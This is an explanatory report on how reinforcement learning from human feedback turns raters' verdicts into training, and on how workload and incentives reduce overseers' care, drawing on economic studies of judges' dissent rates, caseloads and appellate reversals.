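# What Overseers Actually Optimize: How Workload and Incentives Distort the Evaluation of AI Outputs

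## How do overseers' verdicts become an AI system's training, and why compare them with judges?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. People compare a model's outputs and record which one they prefer. Training on these verdicts makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. The release of ChatGPT made the method widely known. As of 2026, it is one of several stages in training commercial AI assistants.

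The people who give these verdicts have their own interests and limited time, so what they reward can drift from what the developer asked them to judge. Courts and government agencies have had this problem for much longer. Their judges and officials have many cases to decide, and whoever employs them can count the decisions far more easily than check them. In this report, an "overseer" is anyone or anything whose verdict on an output is used to approve it, correct it or train on it: a judge, a patent examiner, a rater (a person paid to score or compare AI outputs), a user, or an AI model that grades other models.

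### From one click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects overseers' preferences and fits a second model to them, and finally trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer and suggests a single practice run and then rest. The rater picks the warmer one. Lambert uses this pair to illustrate style, and it also shows why developers need raters, since neither answer contains an error that a program could find.

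Raters record their choices on different scales. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In its early work, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Before training, it reduced each answer to which response the rater preferred, as other developers have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting data as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The triples don't record how long the rater looked. The same work warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, and may favour an answer for its length or its confident tone.

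A pick is also only relative. If both answers are wrong, the "chosen" one is merely the less bad of the two.

The second model is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. Developers most often fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that an overseer prefers A is

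$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The further A's score is above B's, the more likely a rater is to choose A, though never with certainty. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding a hundred points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 7 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. This is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, stresses that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

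Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded picks come out as probable as possible. For each pick the developer computes a loss,

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

and changes the model so as to lower the average. Say the reward model currently puts A two points ahead of B. If the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 2.13, and the push on the score gap is roughly seven times as strong. That is sensible when a surprising pick carries news about quality. The push is exactly as strong when the rater was tired and hit the wrong button.

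*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the formula as accommodating a noisy or unreliable labeller, since an answer with a clearly lower score still has some chance of being preferred. But when many raters share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, the scores reflect that bias as though it were quality.

Raters take no part in the last step. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The click on the presentation answer may eventually have a slight effect on replies about tax forms. Developers usually restrain the process, for example with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the score is only a stand-in for what they want. The 2023 survey adds that developers fit the reward model to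 rank pairs of outputs but then use it to steer a model's behaviour, which can give worse results than the quality of the ranking would suggest.

Developers repeat this cycle because preferences work best when raters compare outputs from a recent version of the model under training. Llama 2's developers collected preferences in 14 stages. Lambert sketches a smaller contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly delivery deadlines set before raters start work. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

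### Who gives the verdicts

Paid raters are the classic example of overseers. They work through a queue of comparisons under detailed written instructions, usually for a vendor rather than directly for the developer. Their pay and pace depend on the terms of the work. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

Users also give verdicts, mostly without thinking of themselves as overseers, when they click a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers in a chat product. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes such feedback as a cheap supplement to internal testing that companies can use to fine-tune their models, though a lack of standards limits how far they do. Users of AI agents, which run commands, edit files or send messages, have more responsibility because many agents ask for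 approval before they act. If the user approves a message, it goes out at once, whether or not anyone ever trains a model on that click. This user also wants the task finished, so the closest courtroom comparison would be a litigant ruling on their own case.

The third kind of overseer is the AI grader, a model that scores or compares model outputs. Lambert estimates that each verdict costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the grader receives two answers and a written principle and selects the answer that better fits the principle. A newer practice is to give the grader a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human verdicts are noisy but not very biased, while AI verdicts are consistent but biased. Two human raters will disagree more than two runs of the same grader, but the grader's mistakes tend to repeat across the whole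 dataset.

Developers use all of these sources, but nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as still central after the initial training, although developers now also use much synthetic material generated from written specifications. For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data, users' chats with the Gemini apps, and synthetic data from other Gemini models. A chat is not itself a verdict, and the summary does not state whether Google trains on thumbs ratings or approvals.

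The European Union requires summaries like Google's. The form has sections for user data and synthetic data, but no field for how many verdicts came from people and how many from machines. Even a perfectly completed form would not show this, and many are far from perfect. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries, found 80 of them but none for another 46 models that it believes need one. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency and gave Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed", partly because Google introduces its list with "for example", so the list may be incomplete. Lambert, who has worked with such data, also treats the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models as unknown. Any confident claim about whether AI graders have mostly replaced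 human raters is a guess.

### What judges and raters have in common

Economists describe this situation with the principal-agent model, in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot observe directly. Courts and rating platforms can easily count verdicts but have trouble measuring the care behind them. A court administrator can see that a judge closed forty cases last month but cannot easily tell whether the judge read the exhibits. A rating platform can also log how long a task stayed open on the screen, but this does not show whether the rater was reading it.

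Appeals give a partial view of that care. When a higher court reverses a ruling, other judges have reviewed it and disagreed. But the losing party must want to appeal and be able to afford it, settled cases rarely get that far, and appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions of fact. A low reversal rate can therefore reflect careful judging, litigants who can't afford to appeal, or a deferential higher court. The rough equivalents in rating are second opinions from other raters and seeded items, which are tasks with known answers that the platform mixes unmarked into the queue. Like appeals, these checks reveal only the errors that someone arranged to look for.

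The better reason to study judges is that courts keep dated records of who decided each case. Many courts also assign cases at random, so over time two judges in the same courthouse receive a similar mix. If their results differ, the cases are probably not the cause. Occasionally, a new deadline or a sudden surge in filings affects some judges but not others, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Little of this kind of evidence is public for raters. Lambert calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline".

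Three terms from the study of courts are useful for both settings.

A *disposal* is the closing of a case, whether or not anyone examined its merits. A lawsuit that the parties settle counts as a disposal, just like one that ends after a three-week trial. Similarly, a comparison on a rating platform counts as a completed task even if the rater read only the first line of each answer before submitting it.

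The *default verdict* is the one that stands if the overseer finds or writes nothing against it. On appeal, the lower court's judgment stands unless the higher court identifies an error that matters. Similarly, a rater who is given a list of possible safety violations and ticks none has passed the answer, and the record looks the same whether the rater searched hard or not at all. A forced choice between two answers has no default, so it is harder to predict which answer a hurried rater will choose.

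A *threshold rejection* is a rejection on a formal or procedural ground, without a judgment on the merits. A court makes one when it dismisses a claim for arriving a day after the time limit, without considering whether the defendant did wrong. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its first "Hard Rule" is that the answer must contain exactly five artifacts. A grader that counts four can mark the answer down without checking whether any of them exist.

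### Where the comparison is weak

A federal judge in the United States holds office for life, barring impeachment, on a salary that Congress cannot cut. If such a judge hurries, the likely motives are leisure, reputation or worry about the backlog. A rater may have work only until the current contract ends, and can lose it after one week of working slowly. Evidence from judges may therefore understate how much counting completed work affects people whose jobs depend on that count.

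Judges also publish their reasons, at least in the cases that matter most, and other people read them, which makes carelessness easier to notice. Having to give reasons also makes some verdicts more work than others, since one ruling may need twenty pages and another only a line. Raters typically give no reasons for their picks. Some forms have a box for notes, but the notes do not enter the basic formula.

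Probably the most important difference is that a court hears two sides. Each party has a reason to tell the judge what the other left out, so even a judge who does little independent checking learns a good deal about a case's weak points. The two answers a rater compares often come from the same model, and neither contains any criticism of the other. If both give the same false date, nobody in the process has a reason to mention it.

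These contrasts are sharpest for the federal bench and weaker for many other officials who judge cases. US immigration judges are Justice Department employees without life tenure, and many of the people who appear before them have no lawyer. Patent examiners ordinarily hear only from the applicant. Evidence about officials like these should apply better to paid raters than evidence about a supreme court.

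The comparison with judges is weakest for AI graders. An AI grader has no salary to protect or backlog to dread, so if it takes shortcuts, they must come from its training and instructions.

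## What do judges maximize?

Pay and the hope of promotion explain much of the effort people put into their jobs, but they explain less about US federal judges, whose salaries do not depend on performance and who seldom move to a higher court. In *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize? (The Same Thing Everybody Else Does)* (1993), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, thought ordinary motives were still enough to explain judges' behavior.

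### Income, leisure and voting

Posner describes a judge by a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each combination of things they could have. In simplified form it is

$$U = U(\text{income},\ \text{leisure},\ \text{voting})$$

More leisure leaves a judge less time for work. Voting means the satisfaction a judge gets from deciding cases. Posner compares it to the satisfaction citizens get from voting in elections, even though a single vote almost never changes the result. He also compares judging to a game that people enjoy only if they follow its rules, so the judge he describes does not simply decide cases by coin toss to save time.

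Judges earn the same salary however hard they work, so their daily choice is mostly between leisure and whatever they get from deciding cases. Casting a vote takes a moment, but working out which vote is right can take days, so the model predicts that judges will cut back on deliberation.

One way to do so is to go along with colleagues. A federal appeal normally goes to a panel of three judges, and two votes decide it. A judge who mildly disagrees with the other two will probably not change the result by dissenting, and would have to write an opinion explaining why they are wrong. Joining them takes no work. The majority's draft is in effect a default verdict, which becomes unanimous unless the third judge dissents.

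### What a dissent costs

Posner later tested this idea with Lee Epstein, a political scientist, and William Landes, an economist. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), they assume that judges dislike effort and weigh the work of dissenting against its likely influence, and they measure both.

A dissent makes work for the dissenter's colleagues as well as the dissenter. In a sample of 1,025 published appeals opinions from 1989–91, the majority opinion averaged 4,733 words when someone dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. Harder cases could produce both longer opinions and more dissents, but a dissent was still associated with about 1,380 extra words after the researchers adjusted for the type of case, the court's workload and whether the panel reversed the lower court. The majority has to answer the dissenter's criticism, and its members may be less accommodating the next time the dissenter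 wants their vote.

The benefit of dissenting looks small. Later opinions from the same circuit (one of the regional appeals courts) never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in the sample, and opinions from other circuits never cited 75. The majority opinions in these cases received about 13 citations inside the circuit and five outside. A dissent does seem to help attract the Supreme Court's attention. The Court agreed to hear 9.0% of cases with a dissent in the appeals court and 1.7% of those without, though this comparison does not adjust for other differences between the cases.

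If dissenting is a burden, busier judges should do it less. Across the 12 regional circuits from 1990 to 2006, 10% more cases per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. That 7% is relative to the dissent rate, which averaged only 2.8% of cases. Epstein and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship at the Supreme Court, where a 10% lighter caseload was associated with about 3.3% more dissents.

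They also looked at the Fifth Circuit, which Congress divided in the early 1980s. Its dissent rate fell from 3.6% before the split to 1.7% afterwards. In their regression, a sharp rise in caseload accounted for the fall, while the number of judges did not. The researchers had expected a drop because judges on a smaller court sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms, but the court had hardly shrunk, from about 15 judges for most of the earlier period to 13 afterwards.

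The contrast between the two levels of court is much larger. At least one justice dissented in 62% of Supreme Court cases, whereas the rate in the appeals courts was 2.6% of all cases and about 8% of those with published opinions. A justice writes eight to ten majority opinions a year and an appeals judge about 54. Nine judges have more opportunities to disagree than three, however, and the paper includes a formula for this. Suppose each judge independently favours the appellant with probability *q*, and a judge who disagrees with the majority is willing to dissent with probability *w*. The chance of at least one dissent among *n* judges is then

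$$w\,[1-q^n-(1-q)^n]$$

With *q* = 0.7, this gives 0.63*w* for three judges and 0.96*w* for nine. The larger number of judges alone would raise the rate by about half, but the Supreme Court's actual rate is more than seven times as high, even among published opinions only. The Court also picks many of its cases because lower courts have disagreed about them, so effort doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

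A low dissent rate can hide a lot of disagreement. Epstein and colleagues imagine a court with seven judges appointed by Democratic presidents and five by Republican ones. A judge who sits with two appointees of the other party disagrees with them 40% of the time, but dissents in only a quarter of those cases. Dissents then appear in about 8% of all cases, which happens to match the real figure for published opinions. If the judges dissented every time they disagreed, dissents would appear in nearly a third of cases.

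Some evidence suggests that silence of this kind is common. Cameron and Kornhauser (2015), in *Rational choice attitudinalism?*, cite Joshua Fischman's analysis of immigration appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which estimated that at least one judge had suppressed a dissent in about 45% of the sampled cases. Fischman's model assumes that dissenting is burdensome for judges, so the figure indicates how common suppressed dissents are only if that assumption is right.

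### Other reasons to agree

Judges may also join a majority because their colleagues have persuaded them, as Douglas Ginsburg, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, argues in *The Behavior of Federal Judges: A View from the DC Circuit* (2015). The judges there meet right after oral argument and try to resolve or narrow their differences, and Ginsburg was surprised to learn that the court's dissent rate was high. In the 1990 figures, however, the D.C. Circuit had the lightest caseload of any circuit, about 67 cases per judge against an average of 130, so its high dissent rate fits the workload explanation rather well.

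The caseload figures treat all cases as equally difficult, a weakness their compilers acknowledge. If the additional cases in a busy circuit are mostly routine, judges will disagree about a smaller share of cases, and the dissent rate will fall even if no judge withholds a dissent to save effort. Judges also seldom record dissents from unpublished decisions, so judges on a court that publishes less may appear to agree more often than they do.

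In their later book, *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), Epstein, Landes and Posner extended the argument to legal doctrine. Rules of standing determine who may sue in federal court. They argue that neither the Constitution's text nor eighteenth-century practice dictates these rules, and that judges' wish to limit their workload should count as one of the motives behind them. This is plausible, but much harder to test than a claim about dissent rates.

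Cameron and Kornhauser object that the book's theory is too loose to guide its statistical analysis. The theory's utility function includes job satisfaction, outside recognition, salary, other income, leisure and a category for everything else, but it doesn't specify how a judge trades one for another. It could therefore fit almost any behaviour. For example, it could explain why a judge often dissents by a desire for self-expression, and why another never does by a desire for leisure or friendly colleagues.

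### The judge who wants to get it right

The rival view is that judges mainly want to do the job well. In *What Do Judges Want?*, Cameron and Kornhauser (2023) model the judge as a worker whose main concern is to decide each case correctly by the judge's own standard, which may include ideology as well as law. They reject the idea of the judge as a social planner, who would have to foresee how every ruling changes the behaviour of drivers, companies and police.

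In one version, each case is a point *x* on a line and the judge's preferred cut-off is *y*. A correct decision is worth 0 to the judge and an incorrect one is worth −|*x* − *y*|, so the loss grows with the distance from the cut-off. For example, if a judge thinks drivers on a certain road should be guilty of speeding above 60 miles an hour, the loss is 2 for wrongly convicting someone who drove at 58 and 30 for wrongly convicting someone who drove at 30.

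Even this judge can be careless, because getting a case right takes work. An appendix to Cameron and Kornhauser's *What Do Judges Want?* adds that work to the model. A trial judge chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of *e*². The chance of avoiding a serious procedural error is also *e*. A trial without such an error is worth λ to the judge and a trial with one is worth −λ, where λ reflects either how scrupulous the judge is or how much the case matters. The expected payoff is

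$$\lambda e-\lambda(1-e)-e^2$$

which is highest at *e* = λ. A judge with λ = 0.9 makes the error in 10% of trials, and one with λ = 0.3 makes it in 70%. Both prefer the right outcome. They differ in how much work they will do for it.

The appendix also considers a court system that makes the judge repeat a flawed trial until it is free of error. The judge is less careful in each attempt because a mistake is no longer final. But a judge who puts effort *e* into each attempt needs 1/*e* attempts on average, so the expected total effort is always 1. Only the most scrupulous judge would put that much effort into a single trial. The model does not count the effort someone must make to find the errors.

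Both accounts therefore treat effort as costly. They disagree about how much a judge cares about the result that the effort buys.

### Telling the motives apart

A drop in dissents under a heavy caseload can't settle this disagreement, because even a judge devoted to getting every case right has less time for each one when the caseload grows, and may save it for the cases that matter most.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* (Ash and MacLeod, 2014) examines what judges do when their workload falls, using records of about 1,700 state supreme court judges from 1947 to 1994. During those years, some states created intermediate appeals courts, which took over part of the supreme court's work. The researchers compared the same judges before and after the change. With fewer cases, the judges wrote longer and better-researched opinions, which later judges cited more often. If they had cared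 only about leisure, they would have worked less and left the quality of their opinions unchanged.

Judges also produced better opinions, and no fewer of them, when states lengthened the terms between elections. In years when they faced a partisan election, they wrote fewer and worse opinions, presumably because campaigning takes time. Pay rises were associated with better work, but only in states where judges had full discretion over which cases to hear. Ash and MacLeod conclude that judges value quality for its own sake, and more so when they control their work.

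Part of the gain in citations may come from which cases judges chose, though, since those with lighter dockets concentrated on more interesting cases. Judges may also have spent some of the freed time on leisure, which their opinions would not show.

The opposite test keeps the caseload the same and makes leisure more attractive. In *Estimating the Effect of Leisure on Judicial Performance*, Clark, Engst and Staton (2018) used the annual US college basketball tournament. Federal appeals judges have more reason to watch when their old university is playing, and the tournament is unrelated to the court's cases. The researchers compared changes in the work of judges whose teams took part with changes in the work of other judges. They found that judges with a team in the tournament wrote opinions more slowly, and that the opinions were of lower quality even after accounting for the extra time.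 We would not expect this if judges were motivated only by duty. But the distraction lasts only a few weeks, so the result shows that leisure influences judges, not that it is their main motive. A change in the caseloads of Israeli judges offers another test of the two views.

Neither experiment separates duty from reputation. State supreme court opinions are public, and other judges notice good ones. Chen (2015), discussing Ash and MacLeod's *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* in a paper of the same title, distinguishes people who act for a social audience from those who act out of duty, whose only audience is themselves. Separating the two motives would require comparing work that colleagues read with work that nobody will see. The distinction matters for raters because nobody will look at most of their verdicts. If reputation made the state judges careful, raters choosing between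 two anonymous answers will show little of that care.

### When careful review pays

A simple inequality has room for both the cost of effort and the wish to do well. Imagine an overseer who can approve an output at a glance or review it carefully first. Careful review is worth the trouble to the overseer only if

$$p \times d \times (a \times L + m) > c$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
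| *p* | Share of outputs that are bad | 2% |
| *d* | Chance that careful review finds a bad output | 0.8 |
| *a* | Audit rate, the chance that someone else checks the verdict | 5% |
| *L* | Penalty to the overseer for a missed error | $25 |
| *m* | The overseer's own satisfaction in catching it | $0.50 |
| *c* | Cost of careful review | $1.67 |

The cost is five minutes of the overseer's time at $20 an hour, and it arises every time. The benefit arises only when the output is bad and the review finds the problem, which happens in 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of reviews. In those cases the overseer avoids an expected penalty of 5% of $25, or $1.25, and gains $0.50 in satisfaction. The average gain per review is

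$$0.02 \times 0.8 \times (0.05 \times 25 + 0.50) = 0.028$$

or about three cents. The cost is some sixty times as high. At $20 an hour, three cents pays for about five seconds of attention.

The example numbers are invented, but changing one at a time shows how hard it is to close the gap. Auditing every verdict raises the gain to about $0.41, still below $1.67. If the audit rate stays at 5%, the penalty for a missed error would have to be roughly $2,100, more than a hundred hours' pay. Even if every output were bad, the gain at that audit rate would be only $1.40.

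The inequality also implies that better AI systems weaken the incentive to check them. If the share of bad outputs falls from 2% to 0.2%, the gain from careful review falls to a tenth of what it was, while each review takes just as long. Each remaining error may be as harmful as before.

The developer has more to lose from a bad output than the overseer does, which creates a principal-agent problem. If each bad output that slips through does $1,000 of damage, a careful review prevents $16 of damage on average and costs $1.67, so the developer should want it. The overseer pays only the $25 penalty, and only if someone notices the mistake.

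For a judge with life tenure, *L* is close to zero in money terms, so the result depends almost entirely on *m*. Posner expects *m* to be modest in many cases, while Ash and MacLeod's evidence suggests that it can be substantial. It probably also varies with the stakes, as λ does in Cameron and Kornhauser's model. With no penalty and the other numbers unchanged, *m* would have to exceed about $104. A judge might easily value preventing a wrongful imprisonment at more than that, but a rater is unlikely to put that value on catching a clumsy paragraph about houseplants.

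### What the inequality leaves out

The model counts bad outputs that an overseer approves but not good ones that an overseer rejects. In the example, 98% of outputs are good, so needless rejections could do more damage than missed errors. Leaving them out also hides a loophole, because an overseer who is penalized only for missed errors can avoid the penalty by rejecting everything unread. The inequality applies only where approving is the easy choice.

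It also treats review as all or nothing. Real overseers can skim, and the first half-minute may reveal the most obvious problems. A 30-second look that caught 40% of bad outputs would cost about $0.17 and, if every verdict were audited, bring in about $0.20. It would be worth doing even though the full five-minute review was not.

How much a judge gives up by reading carefully depends on the terms of work. A rater paid per task loses money by reading slowly, because the same five minutes could have gone into another task. A rater paid by the hour loses nothing unless a quota or boredom makes speed attractive. A user waiting for an AI agent to finish a job may value those five minutes very highly.

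Reputation can give a rater much more to lose than the $25 penalty. A rater who expects to lose a long contract after missing an error could lose far more than a hundred hours' pay, and might review carefully even if audits are rare. Seeded items (test tasks with known answers) can make that threat credible without a second person checking everything. Reputation affects judges more slowly, through citations, criticism from colleagues and reversals on appeal.

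Few people do this arithmetic for each item. Much careful work is a habit learned from training and colleagues, and it can last a long time in a job that does not reward it. Careless habits last too. An overseer who has approved five hundred good outputs in a row may keep skimming after the system changes and the share of bad outputs rises, because they would have to read carefully to notice the increase.

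## Does a heavier caseload change the verdicts?

The longer an overseer's queue, the more cases have to wait while they review one carefully. If careful review affects verdicts, adding cases should change them.

Levy (2014) reports that the average US circuit judge had to review 73 appeals a year in 1950 and 329 in recent years. In the 1980s John Gibbons, a federal appeals judge, noticed that appeals courts were overturning a smaller share of rulings as their caseloads grew, and suspected that they were deferring more to trial judges. Posner suspected the same in 1996, though ten years later he did not have the impression that quality had fallen.

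The long-run trend can't show whether a heavier caseload changes the verdicts, because the cases changed too. Prisoners, for example, began to appeal much more often. If weak appeals grow fastest, the reversal rate falls even when every judge is as careful as before. A better test would use an increase in workload that comes from outside the court and leaves its other cases unchanged.

### A flood of immigration cases

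Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied a sudden rise in the caseloads of two federal appeals courts. In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body that reviews deportation orders. The board, which had normally decided cases in panels of three, began to let single members uphold most deportations without giving reasons. Its output doubled almost at once, and more of the people who lost went on to the federal appeals courts. About three-quarters of them had started their cases in the territory of two courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%.

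Huang counted reversals in civil appeals from the ordinary trial courts, such as contract, copyright and employment cases, rather than studying how the immigration appeals came out. The board had changed how it worked, so a change in the immigration appeals' success rate might reflect the board's decisions rather than the court's attention. The board could not affect the strength of the civil appeals. The immigration cases also skipped the trial courts, so they could not have hurried the judges whose civil rulings were appealed. The two kinds of case overlapped only in the appeals court, where they competed for the same judges and staff.

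The other circuits received far fewer immigration cases, which makes them a baseline. If *R* is the share of civil appeals that end in reversal, the estimated effect of the surge is

$$(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})_{\text{flooded}}-(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes anything that affected all circuits alike, such as a new federal law.

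Three years into the surge, the reversal rates in the Second and Ninth Circuits were each about four percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. Huang counts a decision as a reversal if it undid at least part of the trial court's ruling. Before the surge, the Second Circuit had reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, so the rate fell by roughly a third. The drop remained when Huang excluded cases in which someone had no lawyer, and when he also excluded those involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals.

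A second check comes from an earlier crisis in the Second Circuit, where five of the 13 seats fell vacant between 1996 and early 1998 while the Senate held up nominations. Reversals dropped, then rebounded once new judges arrived. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the court became more Democratic both when reversals fell and when they recovered. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and President Clinton chose the replacements.

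### How much came from dismissals

An appeals court can also leave a ruling standing without reviewing it. Roughly half of all civil appeals are dismissed before a panel of judges considers the merits, either for a procedural defect or because the parties settle. *Measuring Judicial Discretion* (Huang, 2007), an early draft of the same research, estimated that the surge raised the dismissal rate in the two circuits by about seven percentage points. Reversals fell by about seven points as a share of all appeals, and by almost 11 points as a share of the cases panels decided.

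These figures allow a rough split. If *D* is the share of appeals that end in dismissal and *r* is the share of panel decisions that end in reversal, then the overall reversal rate is

$$R=(1-D)\,r$$

Over the whole period, *D* averaged about 49% in the two circuits and *r* averaged about 22%. Raising *D* by seven points lowers the overall rate by about 1.5 points, and lowering *r* by 10.7 points reduces it by about 5.4. Extra dismissals therefore explain around a fifth of the fall, and the panels' own decisions explain the rest.

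This arithmetic assumes that the additional dismissed appeals were about as strong as the others. If staff dismissed an unusual number of strong ones, dismissals would explain more. The court records also do not separate settlements from procedural dismissals, so some of these appellants may have received money in a settlement.

The draft's seven-point fall is larger than the published four because it assumes that reversal rates in the two circuits would have kept rising. The draft also finds a fall of four to five points, with dismissals up by about six, under the assumption that the rates would have levelled off. The lower figure is safer because part of the earlier rise probably just reflected the Second Circuit's recovery from its vacancies.

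Among cases that reached a panel, the share with a published opinion stayed about the same, even though judges have wide freedom over what to publish and say that short unpublished rulings save time.

### The dispute over the American result

*Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* (Lavie, 2016) studied the same surge and reached a different conclusion about the Ninth Circuit. Judges there dissented less, but Lavie found no comparable drop in reversals of civil cases. The Second Circuit reversed less often, by 1.3 percentage points, and took longer to decide cases. Lavie attributed the difference to culture. The Second Circuit kept its tradition of hearing oral argument in nearly every case, so it had to save time elsewhere, while the more flexible Ninth could adjust its procedures.

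*Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, a post by appellate lawyers on the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, points out that the two studies disagree mainly because they use different statistical methods to predict what would have happened without the surge. The lawyers doubt both studies. They show that the Second Circuit's civil reversal rate jumped from under 3% to over 11% during 2005, when immigration filings were still high, and that the Ninth Circuit's rate moved much like the Sixth's, although the Sixth had no comparable surge. Huang would presumably reply that the circuits without a surge held steady as a group, and that no other single circuit matched the pattern. But a swing of eight percentage points in one year is reason to be cautious about an estimated effect of four points, and even more cautious about one of 1.3.

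Lavie also described the Second Circuit's lower reversal rate as a decline in the quality of its decisions. Jon Newman, a former chief judge of the court, replied in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017). He accepted the 1.3-point fall but thought the most likely cause was a slight change in the mix of cases. Lavie had not identified any ruling that the court upheld but should have overturned.

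Newman also questioned how much busier the judges had been. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66% between 2001 and 2005, but the number of cases panels considered rose by only 16%, from 1,325 to 1,531 a year. Many appeals never reach a panel, and the court did not start sending immigration cases to panels in bulk until the end of September 2005. This is a serious objection to reading the surge as 40% more work for each judge. The objection matters less if the strain fell on the staff who screen and prepare cases, because Huang's data cover the court as a whole and can't show who cut back.

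The two sides disagree about which verdict takes less work. Huang cites an appeals judge, Ruggero Aldisert, who warned that busy courts may affirm because a reversal needs a long, researched opinion. Newman says the opposite is often true, because a judge who reverses may need to address only the winning argument, while one who affirms has to answer every major losing argument. He lists four of his own reversals, which run three to seven pages, and four of his affirmances, which run 20 to 35. But Newman picked the examples, and the lawyers at the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog report that reversals take longer in their court. Page counts also leave out the work of finding the winning argument, which a judge must do before writing a reversal.

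### What a lower reversal rate can mean

Even if the surge caused the fall, the courts didn't necessarily make more mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 appeals deserve to succeed. The invented figures below show a court before a surge and two ways it might respond.

| | Before | Busy and less careful | Busy and more deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals among the 100 deserving appeals | 70 | 35 | 55 |
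| Reversals among the 900 others | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong results | 60 | 90 | 50 |

Both busy courts show the same four-point fall, but one makes 50% more mistakes than before. The other makes fewer because it has stopped overturning correct rulings.

Huang takes the deferential version seriously. An appeals court has an advantage over a trial judge largely because it has more time to think. With less time, it may do better to leave the trial judge's ruling alone, and forcing it back to its old reversal rate could add errors. Newman favours a third possibility, that fewer appeals deserved to succeed. The comparison with other circuits makes this less likely but can't exclude it.

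If the court received similar appeals in both periods, and each appeal had a correct result, a four-point gap means that the error rates in the two periods add up to at least four percentage points, whichever appeals deserved to win. The gap doesn't show which period had more errors. Developers have the same difficulty when raters start to report fewer faults in a model's answers. The answers may have improved, or the raters may be missing more faults, or the raters may have stopped flagging things that were fine.

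Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, cite research by Samuel Norris which found that judges' rulings became less consistent under heavy caseloads. This is more direct evidence of error than a falling reversal rate, because two judges who would decide the same case differently cannot both be right.

### A replication and a warning

*Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) reexamined the Second Circuit data. In the original administrative records, reversals fell during the vacancies, recovered, and fell again during the surge, as Huang had found. In CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, reversals stayed flat throughout.

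Howell blames the database, CourtListener, which has nearly all published opinions but far fewer unpublished ones. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't easily be all of it, because Huang's draft found that reversals with published opinions, which CourtListener should contain, also fell in the two circuits combined. The replication confirms that the pattern exists in the official records, but it is not a new test of whether the immigration cases caused it.

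Howell's own study examines the reverse case, in which legislatures added judges to 24 state appeals courts. From more than 700,000 opinions issued between 1970 and 2024, Howell estimates that each new seat raised the reversal rate by 0.50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +1.31. (The paper's results table puts the estimate nearer 0.3.) For a court that gained six judges, that interval runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about eight. The estimate is too imprecise to support a workload effect or to be much evidence against one.

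The paper describes data problems that would affect almost any study of this kind. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, so if a database starts to add unpublished rulings, the measured reversal rate drops even if judges decide cases as they did before. A third of the Virginia opinions in the database are tagged "published", compared with all of Connecticut's. Howell's software classified the outcome differently from Howell in about 14 of 100 test cases. New judges may also think differently from the old ones, so even a clear rise in reversals would not prove that lighter caseloads caused it.

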